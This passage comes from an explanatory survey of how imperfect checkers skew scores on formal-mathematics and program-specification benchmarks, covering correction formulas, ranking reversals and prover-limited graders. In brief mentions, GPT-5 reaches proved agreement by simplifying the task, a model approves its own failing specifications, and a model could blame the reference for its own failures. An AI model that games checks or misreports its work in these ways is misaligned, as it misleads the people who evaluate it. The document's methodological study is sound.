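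The 1983 olympiad problem mentioned earlier shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In its reference, the functions have positive values by type. A model's candidate uses functions on all real numbers and lists the requirement that f(x) is positive for positive x among the conditions in an "if and only if", whereas the variant described earlier assumes it. A hand-written Lean proof shows that the reference and the candidate are equivalent, and Li and colleagues at first labelled them so. But SemantEq-ProofAudit rejected the model's proofs even after four rounds of revision. The team traced the rejections to the candidate's extra claim that every solution is positive, which is true but not stated in the reference, and changed the label to non-equivalent. This applies their criterion consistently, though many mathematicians would probably accept either version as a translation of the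 problem. Because the audit prompted the change, the new label is not an independent test of the audit.

Strict relations also reject many ordinary rewordings. Yu and colleagues themselves judged 787 pairs equivalent, but ACE certified about 32% of them as inequivalent. In one such pair, the reference assumes that each set in a sequence is open and dense, and concludes that some point lies in all of them. The candidate splits the assumption in two and concludes that the intersection is not empty. ACE's verdict is correct for structure-aware equivalence, but a benchmark that treated it as proof of a wrong translation would mark a good answer as an error.

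Whether two statements are SemantEq depends on which theorems are in Lean's library. Li and colleagues assume that theorems of the form "A if and only if B" reflect how mathematicians identify different descriptions of the same thing. Many do, but a deep theorem can also have this form. The library includes Wilson's theorem, by which a number n greater than 1 is prime if and only if it divides (n − 1)! + 1. SemantEq therefore treats replacing one condition with the other as a rewording, although proving the equivalence would take a student real work. Two phrasings can also fail to be SemantEq because nobody has added the theorem that links them, and they become SemantEq once someone does, even though neither statement has changed.

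A formalization can translate the text faithfully without being equivalent to the reference. The exercise about upper and lower bounds comes from a textbook by Walter Rudin, in which ordered sets are linear orders. The candidate, which uses linear orders, is therefore closer to the book than the reference, which also covers partial orders. ProofNetVerif's annotators judged whether a formalization was faithful to the informal text, so they accepted the candidate. Li and colleagues relabelled it because their criterion requires a formalization to make the same claim as the reference.

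## What missed correct answers do to a benchmark score

Once people agree on which outputs count as correct, the gap between a benchmark score and a system's true accuracy depends on two rates. The checker's recall r is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its *false-acceptance rate* f is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts.

Suppose a system gets a share p of its N outputs right. The checker then accepts r·p·N correct outputs and f·(1 − p)·N incorrect ones. Dividing the total by N gives the measured score q:

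q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

In the first section's test on 1,303 pairs of Lean statements, 28.3% of the candidates were correct, and the checker had a recall of 65.6% and no false acceptances. The formula gives a score of 18.6%, which is the 242 acceptances divided by 1,303. This score understates the candidates' accuracy by almost ten points.

Misses lower the score by (1 − r)·p and false acceptances raise it by f·(1 − p). The two effects cancel when the system's accuracy p is f/(f + 1 − r). The score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that grades answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Its scores are too high for every system with an accuracy below 75%. For BEq+, with the recall of 61.8% and the ten false acceptances that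 Li and colleagues measured, the effects cancel at an accuracy of 2.7%, so its scores are too low for every system above that.

### Working back from the score to the accuracy

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to automatic graders. A sound checker has a false-positive rate f of zero, so the accuracy is the score q divided by the recall r. For example, a score of 30% with a recall of 60% means an accuracy of 50%.

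Recall has to come from outputs that people have labelled, and usually there are few of these. When f is zero, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected accuracy reduces to

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·r(1 − r)/m] / r²

where n is the number of outputs that the checker graded and m is the number of correct outputs used to estimate recall. Suppose the checker graded 1,000 outputs and accepted 30% of them, and people supplied 50 correct outputs, of which it accepted 30. The estimate is 50%, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. Grading a million outputs instead of 1,000 only narrows the margin to 11 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 labelled outputs. With 500 of them, and 1,000 graded outputs, the margin is six points.

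At an accuracy of 50%, people have to label about 100 outputs to find 50 correct ones. But those labels alone give an estimate of the accuracy, with a margin of ten points. In this example, that estimate is better than the one from correcting the checker's score.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats one based on human labels alone, assuming that automatic grading costs nothing. For a sound checker and a large sample, this happens when r > 1/(2 − p), where r is the checker's recall and p is the accuracy being measured. Recall must be above 67% when the accuracy is 50%, and above 83% when it is 80%. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the general condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

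### Getting more from the same labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. Suppose again that the checker accepts 30% of a very large set. People label 100 outputs chosen at random and find 50 correct, of which the checker accepted 30. The checker missed the other 20 correct outputs, so we add 20 points to the 30% score and get 50%. If it had also accepted incorrect outputs in the sample, we would subtract one point for each.

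The estimate is the same as before but more precise, because it adds a measured shortfall instead of dividing by an uncertain recall. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance in large samples is always smaller than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also cover a refinement called PPI++, which can be written as

p = h + λ(q − s).

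Here h is the share of the labelled outputs that people found correct, s is the share of them that the checker accepted, and q is the share of the large set that the checker accepted. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and 0 uses the human labels alone. PPI++ picks the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance, so a poor checker gets little weight.

A sound checker allows an even more efficient design. Its acceptances need no labels, so people can use all 100 labels on outputs it refused. In the example, it refuses 70% of outputs, and two in seven of those are correct, which again adds 20 points to the score. The table compares the 95% margins of error for 100 human labels, assuming 50% accuracy, 60% recall, no false acceptances and a very large set of graded outputs.

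| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±11.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±9.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.4 points |
| Labelling only refused outputs | ±6.2 points |

With the last method, 100 labels are as informative as 250 would be without the checker. This gain depends on the checker being sound, because nobody would notice a false acceptance.

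Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels whenever the accuracy changes, which is a drawback when there are many systems to compare. Suppose we reuse the 20-point addition for a second system with an accuracy of 80% and the same recall. Its score is 48%, so we would estimate 68%, whereas dividing the score by the recall gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, since it needs only r and f to stay the same. Most prediction-powered methods also assume that earlier results don't affect the choice of what to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings where earlier votes decide which pair of models people compare next.

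### When the order of systems survives

Often nobody needs the exact accuracy, only which of two systems is better. The case for using an incomplete checker then rests on three premises:

1. Its acceptances are right, so the score is r·p.
2. Its recall is about the same for every system, so scores are proportional to accuracies.
3. It accepts enough outputs for the differences between systems to stand out from chance.

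If all three hold, the ranking by score matches the ranking by accuracy, however low the recall is.

The first premise is stronger than a ranking requires. If r and f are the same for every system, the score is f + (r − f)·p, which still rises with accuracy p as long as r is larger than f. False acceptances can change a ranking when some systems get more of them than others, which is how text-to-SQL systems could change places once SpotIt searched for counterexamples. A sound checker prevents this because it never accepts a wrong answer.

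The second premise is the one most likely to fail. Take two systems and a perfectly sound checker:

| | Accuracy | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| System B | 50% | 65% | 32.5% |

System A is ten points more accurate than System B but ranks second. Running more problems would only make the wrong order look more certain. A keeps its lead only if the ratio of A's accuracy to B's, here 1.2, is larger than the ratio of the verifier's recall on B's correct answers to its recall on A's, here 1.3. If A's accuracy were 45% and B's 44%, A would stay ahead only if the verifier's recall were less than about 2% higher for B than for A in relative terms, and few people who publish leaderboards could show that it is.

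Recall can differ between systems even if neither writes in an unusual style. BEq+, for example, has a recall of 62.5% on short references but only 29.6% on long ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of short and long exercises, suppose one system gets 60% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones right, for an accuracy of 40%, while another gets 45% of each. With BEq+'s recalls applied to both systems and no false acceptances, the first scores 21.7% and the second 20.7%. The second system is more accurate but scores lower because a larger share of its correct answers are on long exercises, where BEq+ misses more of them.

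Correcting both scores with a shared r and f cannot repair this. The correction subtracts the same number from each score and divides both results by the same number, which preserves the order and widens the gap. In a real case from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The shared correction increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's r − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the actual gap.

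That judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, whereas a sound checker with a recall of 60% is much more useful. Fiedler's mathematics questions are closer to the ordinary case. The two models had almost equal accuracy on these questions, and the judge's r − f did not differ detectably between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring r and f separately for each model before sharing them, and warns that finding no detectable difference does not prove that sharing is safe. This means people have to label outputs from every model at least once, which reduces how much labelling sharing avoids.

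The third premise is about sample size. Suppose two systems with accuracies of 50% and 40% each attempt 184 problems. With perfect grading, the expected gap is ten points, or 1.9 times its standard error if we treat the two results as independent. With a sound checker whose recall is 50%, the expected gap is five points, only 1.2 times its standard error. Distinguishing the systems equally well would then take nearly three times as many problems. When scores are near zero, the benchmark can hardly distinguish systems at all.

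### Sixty-five settings graded by people and by BEq+

Poiroux and colleagues tested how well these premises hold for BEq+. They graded the outputs of 65 settings both by hand and automatically. Each setting combined a model, a way of using it, and either the validation or the test half of ProofNet#, their corrected version of a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. They measured how closely each automatic score followed the accuracy found by hand.

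| Automatic score | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that Lean finds well-formed | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| BEq_L (library search only) | 0.966 | 0.846 |
| BEq+ | 0.974 | 0.872 |

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie on a straight line. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of settings ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, BEq+'s coefficient of 0.872 means it ranks about 94% of pairs in the right order, compared with 78% for the well-formedness test.

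BEq_L ranked the settings almost as well as BEq+, despite a recall of only 30.9%. This is good evidence that low recall alone does little damage to a ranking. The well-formedness test, by contrast, has 100% recall, because every correct formalization is well-formed, but the rate at which it accepts wrong outputs varies widely. In one pair of test settings, 84.2% of Llemma 34B's outputs were well-formed and 28.3% were correct, while 70.1% of GPT-4o's were well-formed and 45.1% were correct. By the score formula, the test accepted 78% of Llemma's wrong outputs and 46% of GPT-4o's.

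The high correlations for BEq+ are less impressive than they look, though. All 65 settings come from five language models and one ensemble, and their accuracies as judged by humans range from 3.3% to 48.4%. Most pairs of settings differ so much in accuracy that almost any sensible checker would order them correctly, but someone choosing between models usually needs to compare models with similar accuracy.

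Twenty of the settings use the test exercises, which gives 190 pairs to compare. From the published figures, BEq+ ranks 178 of these pairs in the same order as the human graders and seven in the opposite order, and the other five are tied on one of the two measures. But among the 37 pairs whose human accuracies differ by less than five points, BEq+ reverses five and ties four, so it fails to give the right order in about a quarter of these close comparisons.

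Some reversals are larger. GPT-4-turbo, writing one formalization per exercise, had an accuracy of 22.8% and a BEq+ score of 16.8%. Llemma 34B, using the best of the selection methods, had a higher accuracy (28.3%) but a lower score (14.7%). It had ten more correct answers than GPT-4-turbo and four fewer acceptances. The ensemble, choosing randomly among its well-formed candidates, had 19 more correct answers than GPT-4-turbo and four fewer acceptances. On the validation exercises, Llemma 34B again had a higher accuracy but a lower score than GPT-4o with one attempt (29.5% and 13.1%, against 26.2% and 16.4%).

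### Gains that shrink or grow

Poiroux and colleagues' main result concerns a method for improving formalizations. A model writes 50 candidates, Lean discards those that are not well-formed, and a program picks the one most similar to the rest. The table compares this method with a single attempt on the test exercises. The last column shows the BEq+ score divided by the accuracy, a ratio that is close to the recall when there are few false acceptances.

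| Model | Attempts | Accuracy | BEq+ score | Score ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.00 |
| Llama3 8B | 50 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 0.77 |
| Llemma 7B | 1 | 10.9% | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| Llemma 7B | 50 | 29.3% | 17.9% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 31.0% | 18.5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 45.1% | 23.4% | 0.52 |

BEq+ ranks all six rows correctly, but the ratio in the last column varies from 0.52 to 1.00, so the sizes of the improvements are wrong. According to the human graders, the method improved GPT-4o by 14.1 points and Llama3 8B by 8.7. The BEq+ gains were 4.9 and 5.9 points respectively, so someone with only the automatic scores would conclude that the weaker model benefited more.

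Some of the variation in the ratio is due to chance. The first row is based on six exercises, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.52 for GPT-4o is well within the noise. The gap between Llama3 8B's 0.77 and GPT-4o's 0.52, both with 50 attempts, is harder to attribute to chance. Exercise length may explain part of this gap. If stronger models get more of the long exercises right, BEq+ will miss a larger share of their successes, and its scores will rise more slowly than accuracy. This explanation is a guess, since Llemma 7B's ratio did not fall as its accuracy rose.

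The newest of these models dates from May 2024. Current models make different mistakes and get far more exercises right, so we cannot infer from the correlation or the ratios what BEq+ would miss in their outputs. The audits of ProofNetVerif have the same limitation, because its formalizations come from the same 2024 study.

### The labels behind the recall

The quality of a correction depends on the labels used to estimate r and f, and for ProofNetVerif the choice of labels matters more than sampling error. Li and colleagues' relabelling, for example, raised BEq+'s measured recall from 48.8% to 61.8%. If a new system gets a BEq+ score of 30%, its corrected accuracy is 61% under the original labels and 48% under the revised ones. Both calculations are right, but they use slightly different definitions of "correct".

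The other review has a similar effect. BEq+ accepted 43% of the 1,127 "equivalent" pairs that Yu and colleagues examined, but 61% if we leave out the 340 that they disputed. Both reviews mainly removed pairs that BEq+ had refused, which raises recall automatically, so the fact that two teams arrived at nearly the same figure doesn't establish that BEq+'s true recall is about 61%.

In one of the disputed pairs, the reference states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd natural number n. The candidate states the same for every integer n that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, and also expresses the conclusion as a remainder. Yu and colleagues count the change from natural numbers to integers as a different claim. But if a benchmark tests whether a formalization is faithful to a textbook exercise about odd numbers, many graders would accept the candidate, and BEq+'s rejection of it would be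 a missed correct answer. Such a benchmark should use the lower recall figure.

The human accuracies in the BEq+ study come from the same round of annotation as the disputed labels, so they are uncertain too, and so are the reversals. Llemma 34B had ten more correct answers than GPT-4-turbo by the original labels, but if more of its answers were of the disputed kind, its real lead could be smaller or absent, and BEq+ might have ranked the two models correctly. Checking this would require recounting each setting's accuracy under the revised labels.

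## When a failed proof reflects the prover, not the output

When a checker accepts an output only if a prover can prove it correct, its recall depends on how good the prover is. If the proofs are hard enough, the score measures theorem proving more than the quality of the outputs. The problem is especially serious for program specifications, because a model can write a correct specification that no available prover can prove correct.

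A specification states what a program should do without saying how. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, use the function sort_third as an example. It sorts the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the rest of the list alone, so [5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6] becomes [3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6]. The specification relates an input list to an output list through three conditions:

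1. The output is a rearrangement of the input.
2. At every position not divisible by three, the output has the same element as the input.
3. If i and j are positions divisible by three and i comes before j, the output's element at i is at most its element at j.

Without the first condition, the specification would also accept [0, 1, 2, 0, 4, 6] as an output for this input. A specification can be too permissive in this way, or so strict that it rejects correct outputs.

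Suppose a model replaces the third condition with "each element at a position divisible by three is at most the element three places later". The two versions are equivalent, but proving this for lists of every length requires induction on the distance between i and j, chaining one comparison for every three places. A single case is much easier to prove. For the six-element list above, both versions reduce to 3 ≤ 5.

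### Grading one case at a time

Yang and colleagues presented a grader called COINS at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives a language model a specification and a single input-output pair, and asks for a proof that the specification accepts the pair. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checks the proof.

The tests come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and average 756 correct input-output pairs per problem. COINS adds ten wrong pairs per problem by altering the reference program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and recording an input together with the wrong output it produces. A specification passes if the prover can show that it accepts every correct pair and cannot show that it accepts any wrong one.

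To find the best prover, Yang and colleagues had researchers with years of theorem-proving experience write and review a specification for every problem. Six models then tried to prove the correct pairs for these specifications. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, proving the first pair for 75.61% of the specifications but all pairs for only 30.49%. Requiring every proof to succeed is harsh, because a prover with an independent 99.9% chance of proving each pair would prove all 756 pairs only 47% of the time.

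The table shows the share of specifications for which the prover handled every correct pair.

| Model | Expert specifications, model as prover | Own specifications, model as prover | Own specifications, Gemini as prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 30.49% | 28.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 16.46% | 7.32% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 19.51% | 10.98% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 7.32% | 0.61% | 4.27% |
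| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.66% | 0.00% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.22% |

The last column gives the official COINS scores, which range from 1.22% to 28.05%. The ranking of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus depends on the prover. When each model proves its own cases, Claude passes 18 specifications and GPT-5 passes 12, but when Gemini is the prover, GPT-5 passes 25 and Claude passes 24. The specifications are the same in both columns, so Claude's lead in the first comparison came from its proofs.

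The model sometimes failed to prove simple goals. In one test of sort_third, the input and output lists were identical, so it could have shown that one was a rearrangement of the other by using a theorem in Rocq's library that every list is a rearrangement of itself. Instead, it tried to match the lists element by element and eventually applied a theorem about rearrangements to the goal 2 = 2.

Using one prover for every model removes differences in proving skill, but some styles of specification may still be easier for that prover than others. When Yang and colleagues wrote a version of the expert specifications without custom recursive functions, Gemini's success rate dropped substantially, although the specifications described the same behaviour.

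We can't simply use the expert specifications to correct the scores either. If we take 30.49% as the recall and divide Gemini's score by it, as in the previous section, we get an accuracy of 92%, but only 78.05% of Gemini's specifications compile. Either Gemini's specifications are easier to prove than the experts', or some of the expert or accepted specifications are wrong.

### How much is the prover's fault?

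Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of specification quality from that of the prover. In their baseline, each model proves its own specifications. Replacing these with expert specifications raised the average score by 5.08 percentage points, while instead replacing the prover with Gemini raised it by 3.05. They conclude that specification quality has the larger effect, though the prover also matters a lot.

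These figures understate both effects. Making both changes at once raises the average score from 7.83% to 30.49%, a gain of 22.7 points, which is nearly three times the sum of the separate gains. The score behaves roughly like accuracy multiplied by recall, so improving one does little while the other is low. Each change matters about equally once the other is in place. Switching to Gemini as the prover adds 17.6 points when the specifications are already expert-written, compared with 19.6 for switching to expert specifications when Gemini is already the prover.

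"Specification quality" also depends heavily on correct syntax. Only 14.63% of GPT-4o's specifications and 7.93% of DeepSeek-V3.1's were valid Rocq code, so much of the gain from using expert specifications may come simply from their compiling.

### The weak check on wrong outputs

COINS asks Gemini to judge whether a specification accepts an input-output pair, and to write a proof only if the answer is yes. If Gemini answers no, or tries and fails to find a proof, COINS counts the pair as rejected without proving that the specification rejects it. A weak prover therefore makes a specification look worse on correct pairs but better on wrong ones.

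The wrong pairs eliminated none of the 107 model-written specifications that had passed on the correct pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification that passes many varied tests is usually precise. But correct pairs can't reveal that a specification is too permissive, since one that accepts every output would pass them all. These problems are simple, so the models may well have written precise specifications, but the result would be the same if Gemini had missed the permissive ones.

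### Is full equivalence really worse?

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter test in *CLEVER*. For each of 161 HumanEval problems, a model must write a Lean specification without seeing the reference specification, then prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. The whole process is limited to 600 seconds.

Five of the six setups tested completed all the steps for one problem (0.621%), adding two integers, and the sixth completed them for none. The problem's reference is "the result minus x minus y equals 0", and a model had to prove this equivalent to "the result equals x + y".

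Yang and colleagues contrast the 0.621% with their own range of scores and argue that CLEVER barely distinguishes between models. That is true of CLEVER's original results, but the comparison makes COINS look better than it should. To count toward the 0.621%, a model also had to produce a verified program, whereas the equivalence proof alone succeeded on one to three problems, depending on the setup. CLEVER's models were also older. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in both studies. When they had to prove their own COINS cases, GPT-4o passed one specification and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none, so easier proofs did not raise these two models' scores. Much of the spread in COINS comes from newer models and from Gemini's proofs.

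A separate experiment gives better evidence against relying on equivalence proofs. For 29 problems, Yang and colleagues had both an expert specification and a model-written one that had passed COINS. They tried to prove each pair equivalent and succeeded for nine. For three more they proved only one direction, but inspection by hand showed that all three pairs were equivalent. The equivalence test therefore missed three of the 12 pairs known to be equivalent. If the other 17 pairs are also equivalent, it missed 20 of 29.

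### Running the specification

When proof attempts fail, a grader can sometimes run the specification on tests instead. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) provides a reference specification for each of its 189 Lean tasks, and its grader falls back on tests if attempts to prove equivalence are inconclusive. OpenAI's o3 wrote acceptable specifications for 52.3% of the tasks, but it succeeded only 4.9% of the time in the separate task of proving programs correct. A grader that depended on proofs of similar difficulty could have missed most of the good specifications. Tests make the score less dependent on the prover, but a specification accepted on tests is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the reference.

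*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference. In its 581 tasks, taken from the programming competition site Codeforces, models write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. A specification has to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases it has to reject come from "hacks", tests that competitors wrote to break each other's programs.

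For each test case, the grader first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the grader translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it, which can reveal a mistake in the specification without a proof. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, but the specification only requires that the number be at the given position. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the code accepts position 3, although the correct answer is 1 (counting from 0).

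The models scored between 21.5% and 77.8%. GPT-5.3-codex's specifications accepted all valid inputs and correct outputs on 76.6% of tasks, but its score fell to 57.8% when invalid inputs and wrong outputs also counted. This makes the zero in COINS look more suspicious, although Codeforces problems are harder and leave more room for error. Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 (25.7%) that compiled but had failed a test. COINS relies on a model's judgement for its wrong pairs, though judging a single pair is probably easier than judging a whole specification.

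Passing the tests proves nothing about other inputs. The specification must also use features that the grader can turn into code, so "for all" and "there is" have to range over limited sets of values. A correct specification that goes beyond these features can fail, so a failure may still reflect the grader rather than the specification. The effect seems modest, since for at least 86% of the tasks some model wrote a specification that could run and passed every test. The translation into code isn't proven correct either. Verus originally required such a proof, but Agarwal and colleagues removed that requirement because the proof could fail even when the code was good enough for testing.

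### Comparing the specification with the program

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference with the model's own program. The model writes a program and a specification in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover. Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification allows no output except the program's. If a program returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a, the second proof fails because, for a = 3 and b = 5, the specification also allows 4.

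Because the benchmark doesn't need expert references, it could grow to 2,389 problems. But a program and its specification can agree and still solve the wrong problem. On a set of newly composed problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of proved agreement, at 2.65%, and often achieved it by simplifying the task. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into English and use a language model to compare it with the original request. This reintroduces the kind of judge that missed a quarter of the errors in Agarwal and colleagues' test.

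The method still depends on the prover. Dafny often needs hints about what stays true during a loop, and without them it can fail to prove a correct program. The second proof also rules out tasks with several right answers, such as returning any position where a number appears, because a correct specification allows several outputs and the program returns only one.

### What happened when the provers improved

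The most direct evidence comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which reran CLEVER with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The models ran as agents with Lean search tools and had up to an hour per attempt, or four hours for Kimi. The number of problems solved from start to finish rose from one to as many as 59 of 161. Better models, better tools and more time all contributed.

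The reasons for the remaining failures also changed. The table shows the results of Claude's first attempts to prove its 161 specifications equivalent to the references, along with Claude's diagnosis of the failures.

| Outcome | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Reference is wrong | 66 |
| Both are reasonable but differ | 22 |
| Claude's specification is wrong | 9 |
| Both are wrong | 1 |
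| Ran out of time | 4 |

By this account, only four of the 102 failures occurred because the model could not finish a proof. People checked the most important diagnoses, which matters because a model could wrongly attribute its own failures to the reference. After all the runs, Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were faulty, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

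A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, someone who meant "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element" might write "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version for an empty list.

Over three rounds of prompting, Claude proved at least one specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of the 80 problems with sound references. For 13 others, its interpretation of the problem differed from the reference, most often over which inputs the program should handle. On the remaining two, it failed to produce a valid specification. So for a strong prover on short functions, almost none of the low scores were still due to proof difficulty, and most were due to bad references and ambiguous questions.

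The weaker models failed to finish more proofs. In 805 attempts at proving equivalence or correctness, Claude left 27 unfinished, GPT-5.4 59 and Kimi 170. When each model has to prove its own specifications, Kimi loses much more of its score to failed proofs than Claude does. A benchmark meant to compare specifications should therefore use the same strong prover for all of them.

Stronger provers also accept more unrelated theorems as equivalent, but program specifications mostly avoid this problem, as the rule about administrator accounts did. The exception is specifications that no program can satisfy, because CLEVER counts any two of them as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences that hold only for this reason. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications on each input separately, or requiring a working program for each specification.

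Success rates for proofs about VERINA's programs have improved too. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave several provers 183 tasks whose reference programs and specifications were correct. The best prover, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, completed 159 (87%). This isn't directly comparable with o3's 4.9%, because o3 had only one attempt per task and no feedback from Lean. But the gap suggests that much of the early difficulty came from the provers and how people used them.

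Provers have improved since these experiments, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 shows. COINS's 30.49% came from a late-2025 model with three attempts per proof, so it is very likely far below what a current prover would achieve. However, the evidence for stronger provers comes from short, self-contained functions. Sosso and colleagues recommend moving to programs with many functions or whole code repositories, because CLEVER no longer separates the best models. Those proofs will be longer, so they could again fail because the prover is too weak, even when the output is correct.

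## Selecting, filtering and training with an incomplete checker

Every correct answer that a checker misses lowers a benchmark score, but misses matter less in some other uses. Someone who samples twenty database queries to get one good one only needs the checker to accept at least one correct sample. People who build training data can accept losing some correct examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the checker's verdicts, the damage depends on the kind of errors the checker makes.

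### Choosing one output from many

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A checker with recall r then gives us a correct, accepted sample with probability r·p per draw. All k draws fail to do so with probability (1 − r·p)^k, so the chance of at least one accepted correct sample is

1 − (1 − r·p)^k.

The checker may also accept wrong samples. By the score formula, a checker with a false-acceptance rate of f accepts a share r·p + f·(1 − p) of all samples, so the probability that an accepted sample is correct is

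r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

The table compares a strict and a lenient checker for a model that is right 20% of the time.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 95% |
| False-acceptance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of an accepted correct sample in 10 draws | 65% | 88% |
| Chance of an accepted correct sample in 20 draws | 88% | 99% |
| Share of accepted samples that are correct | 71% | 54% |

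With a recall of 50%, the strict checker needs twice as many draws on average to reach its first acceptance, ten instead of five. More draws can't make up for the lenient checker's lower precision. If we keep the first sample it accepts, that sample is right 54% of the time, however many draws we allow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an earlier study of code generation that reached the same conclusion, that false acceptances set a ceiling which no amount of computing can raise. A sound checker has no such ceiling because it never accepts a wrong sample.

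False acceptances do much more damage on hard problems. If the model is right only 2% of the time, 17% of the strict checker's acceptances are correct, compared with 9% for the lenient checker.

The first formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to recognize every correct sample, which is usually false. Suppose instead that it recognizes every correct answer on half of the problems and none on the other half, where the model always writes its answer in a form the checker doesn't recognize. Average recall is still 50%, but twenty draws now succeed 49% of the time instead of 88%, and more draws can never raise this above 50%.

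Real misses fall between these two cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a correlation of 0.53 between rule-based checkers' failures on eight answers to the same problem, where 0 would mean the failures are independent and 1 would mean all eight answers fail or none do. Some of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems. Where the form of the answer causes the failures, asking the model for a different form should help more than sampling another answer.

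### Filtering training data

When people use a checker to filter training data, its precision is the share of the kept examples that are good, and its recall is the share of the good examples that are kept. Jana and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write Lean versions of 18,747 theorems and proofs from existing Lean libraries. Lean accepted 16,570 of them, and BEq+ proved 12,500 of those equivalent to the reference. A learned judge, which compares the Lean statement with the English text, accepted 13,744.

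The judge accepted 2,638 statements that BEq+ had not, and rejected 1,395 that BEq+ had accepted. Jana and colleagues write that BEq+ "certifies" the 2,638 as inequivalent, but a failed proof search doesn't prove inequivalence, so some may be good examples. The judge's acceptance doesn't prove that they are equivalent either. In another collection, it accepted ten of 70 statements whose conclusion was just "True".

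Replacing the quarter of examples that BEq+ rejected would be cheap, at about six cents per example. The bias from filtering is harder to fix, because BEq+ rejects a larger share of correct long statements than of correct short ones. If a collection had equal numbers of correct short and long statements, BEq+'s measured recalls imply that 68% of those passing the filter would be short, so a model trained on them would get too few long ones. Jana and colleagues released all the examples that compile, with both verdicts attached, so that users can choose their own filter.

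### How rule-based checkers compare answers

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics uses problems with a short final answer, and a rule-based program compares that answer with the reference. Math-Verify, from the company Hugging Face, is a common choice. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward built on it:

1. Extract the answer that follows the model's reasoning.
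2. Parse it and write the result as a standard string.
3. Accept if this string matches the reference.
4. Otherwise, call Math-Verify's own comparison function.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits Math-Verify alongside a simpler checker. The simpler checker compares strings, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, and finally uses the algebra program SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal. Prime Verifier, another widely used checker, also recognizes some equivalent expressions that are typeset differently.

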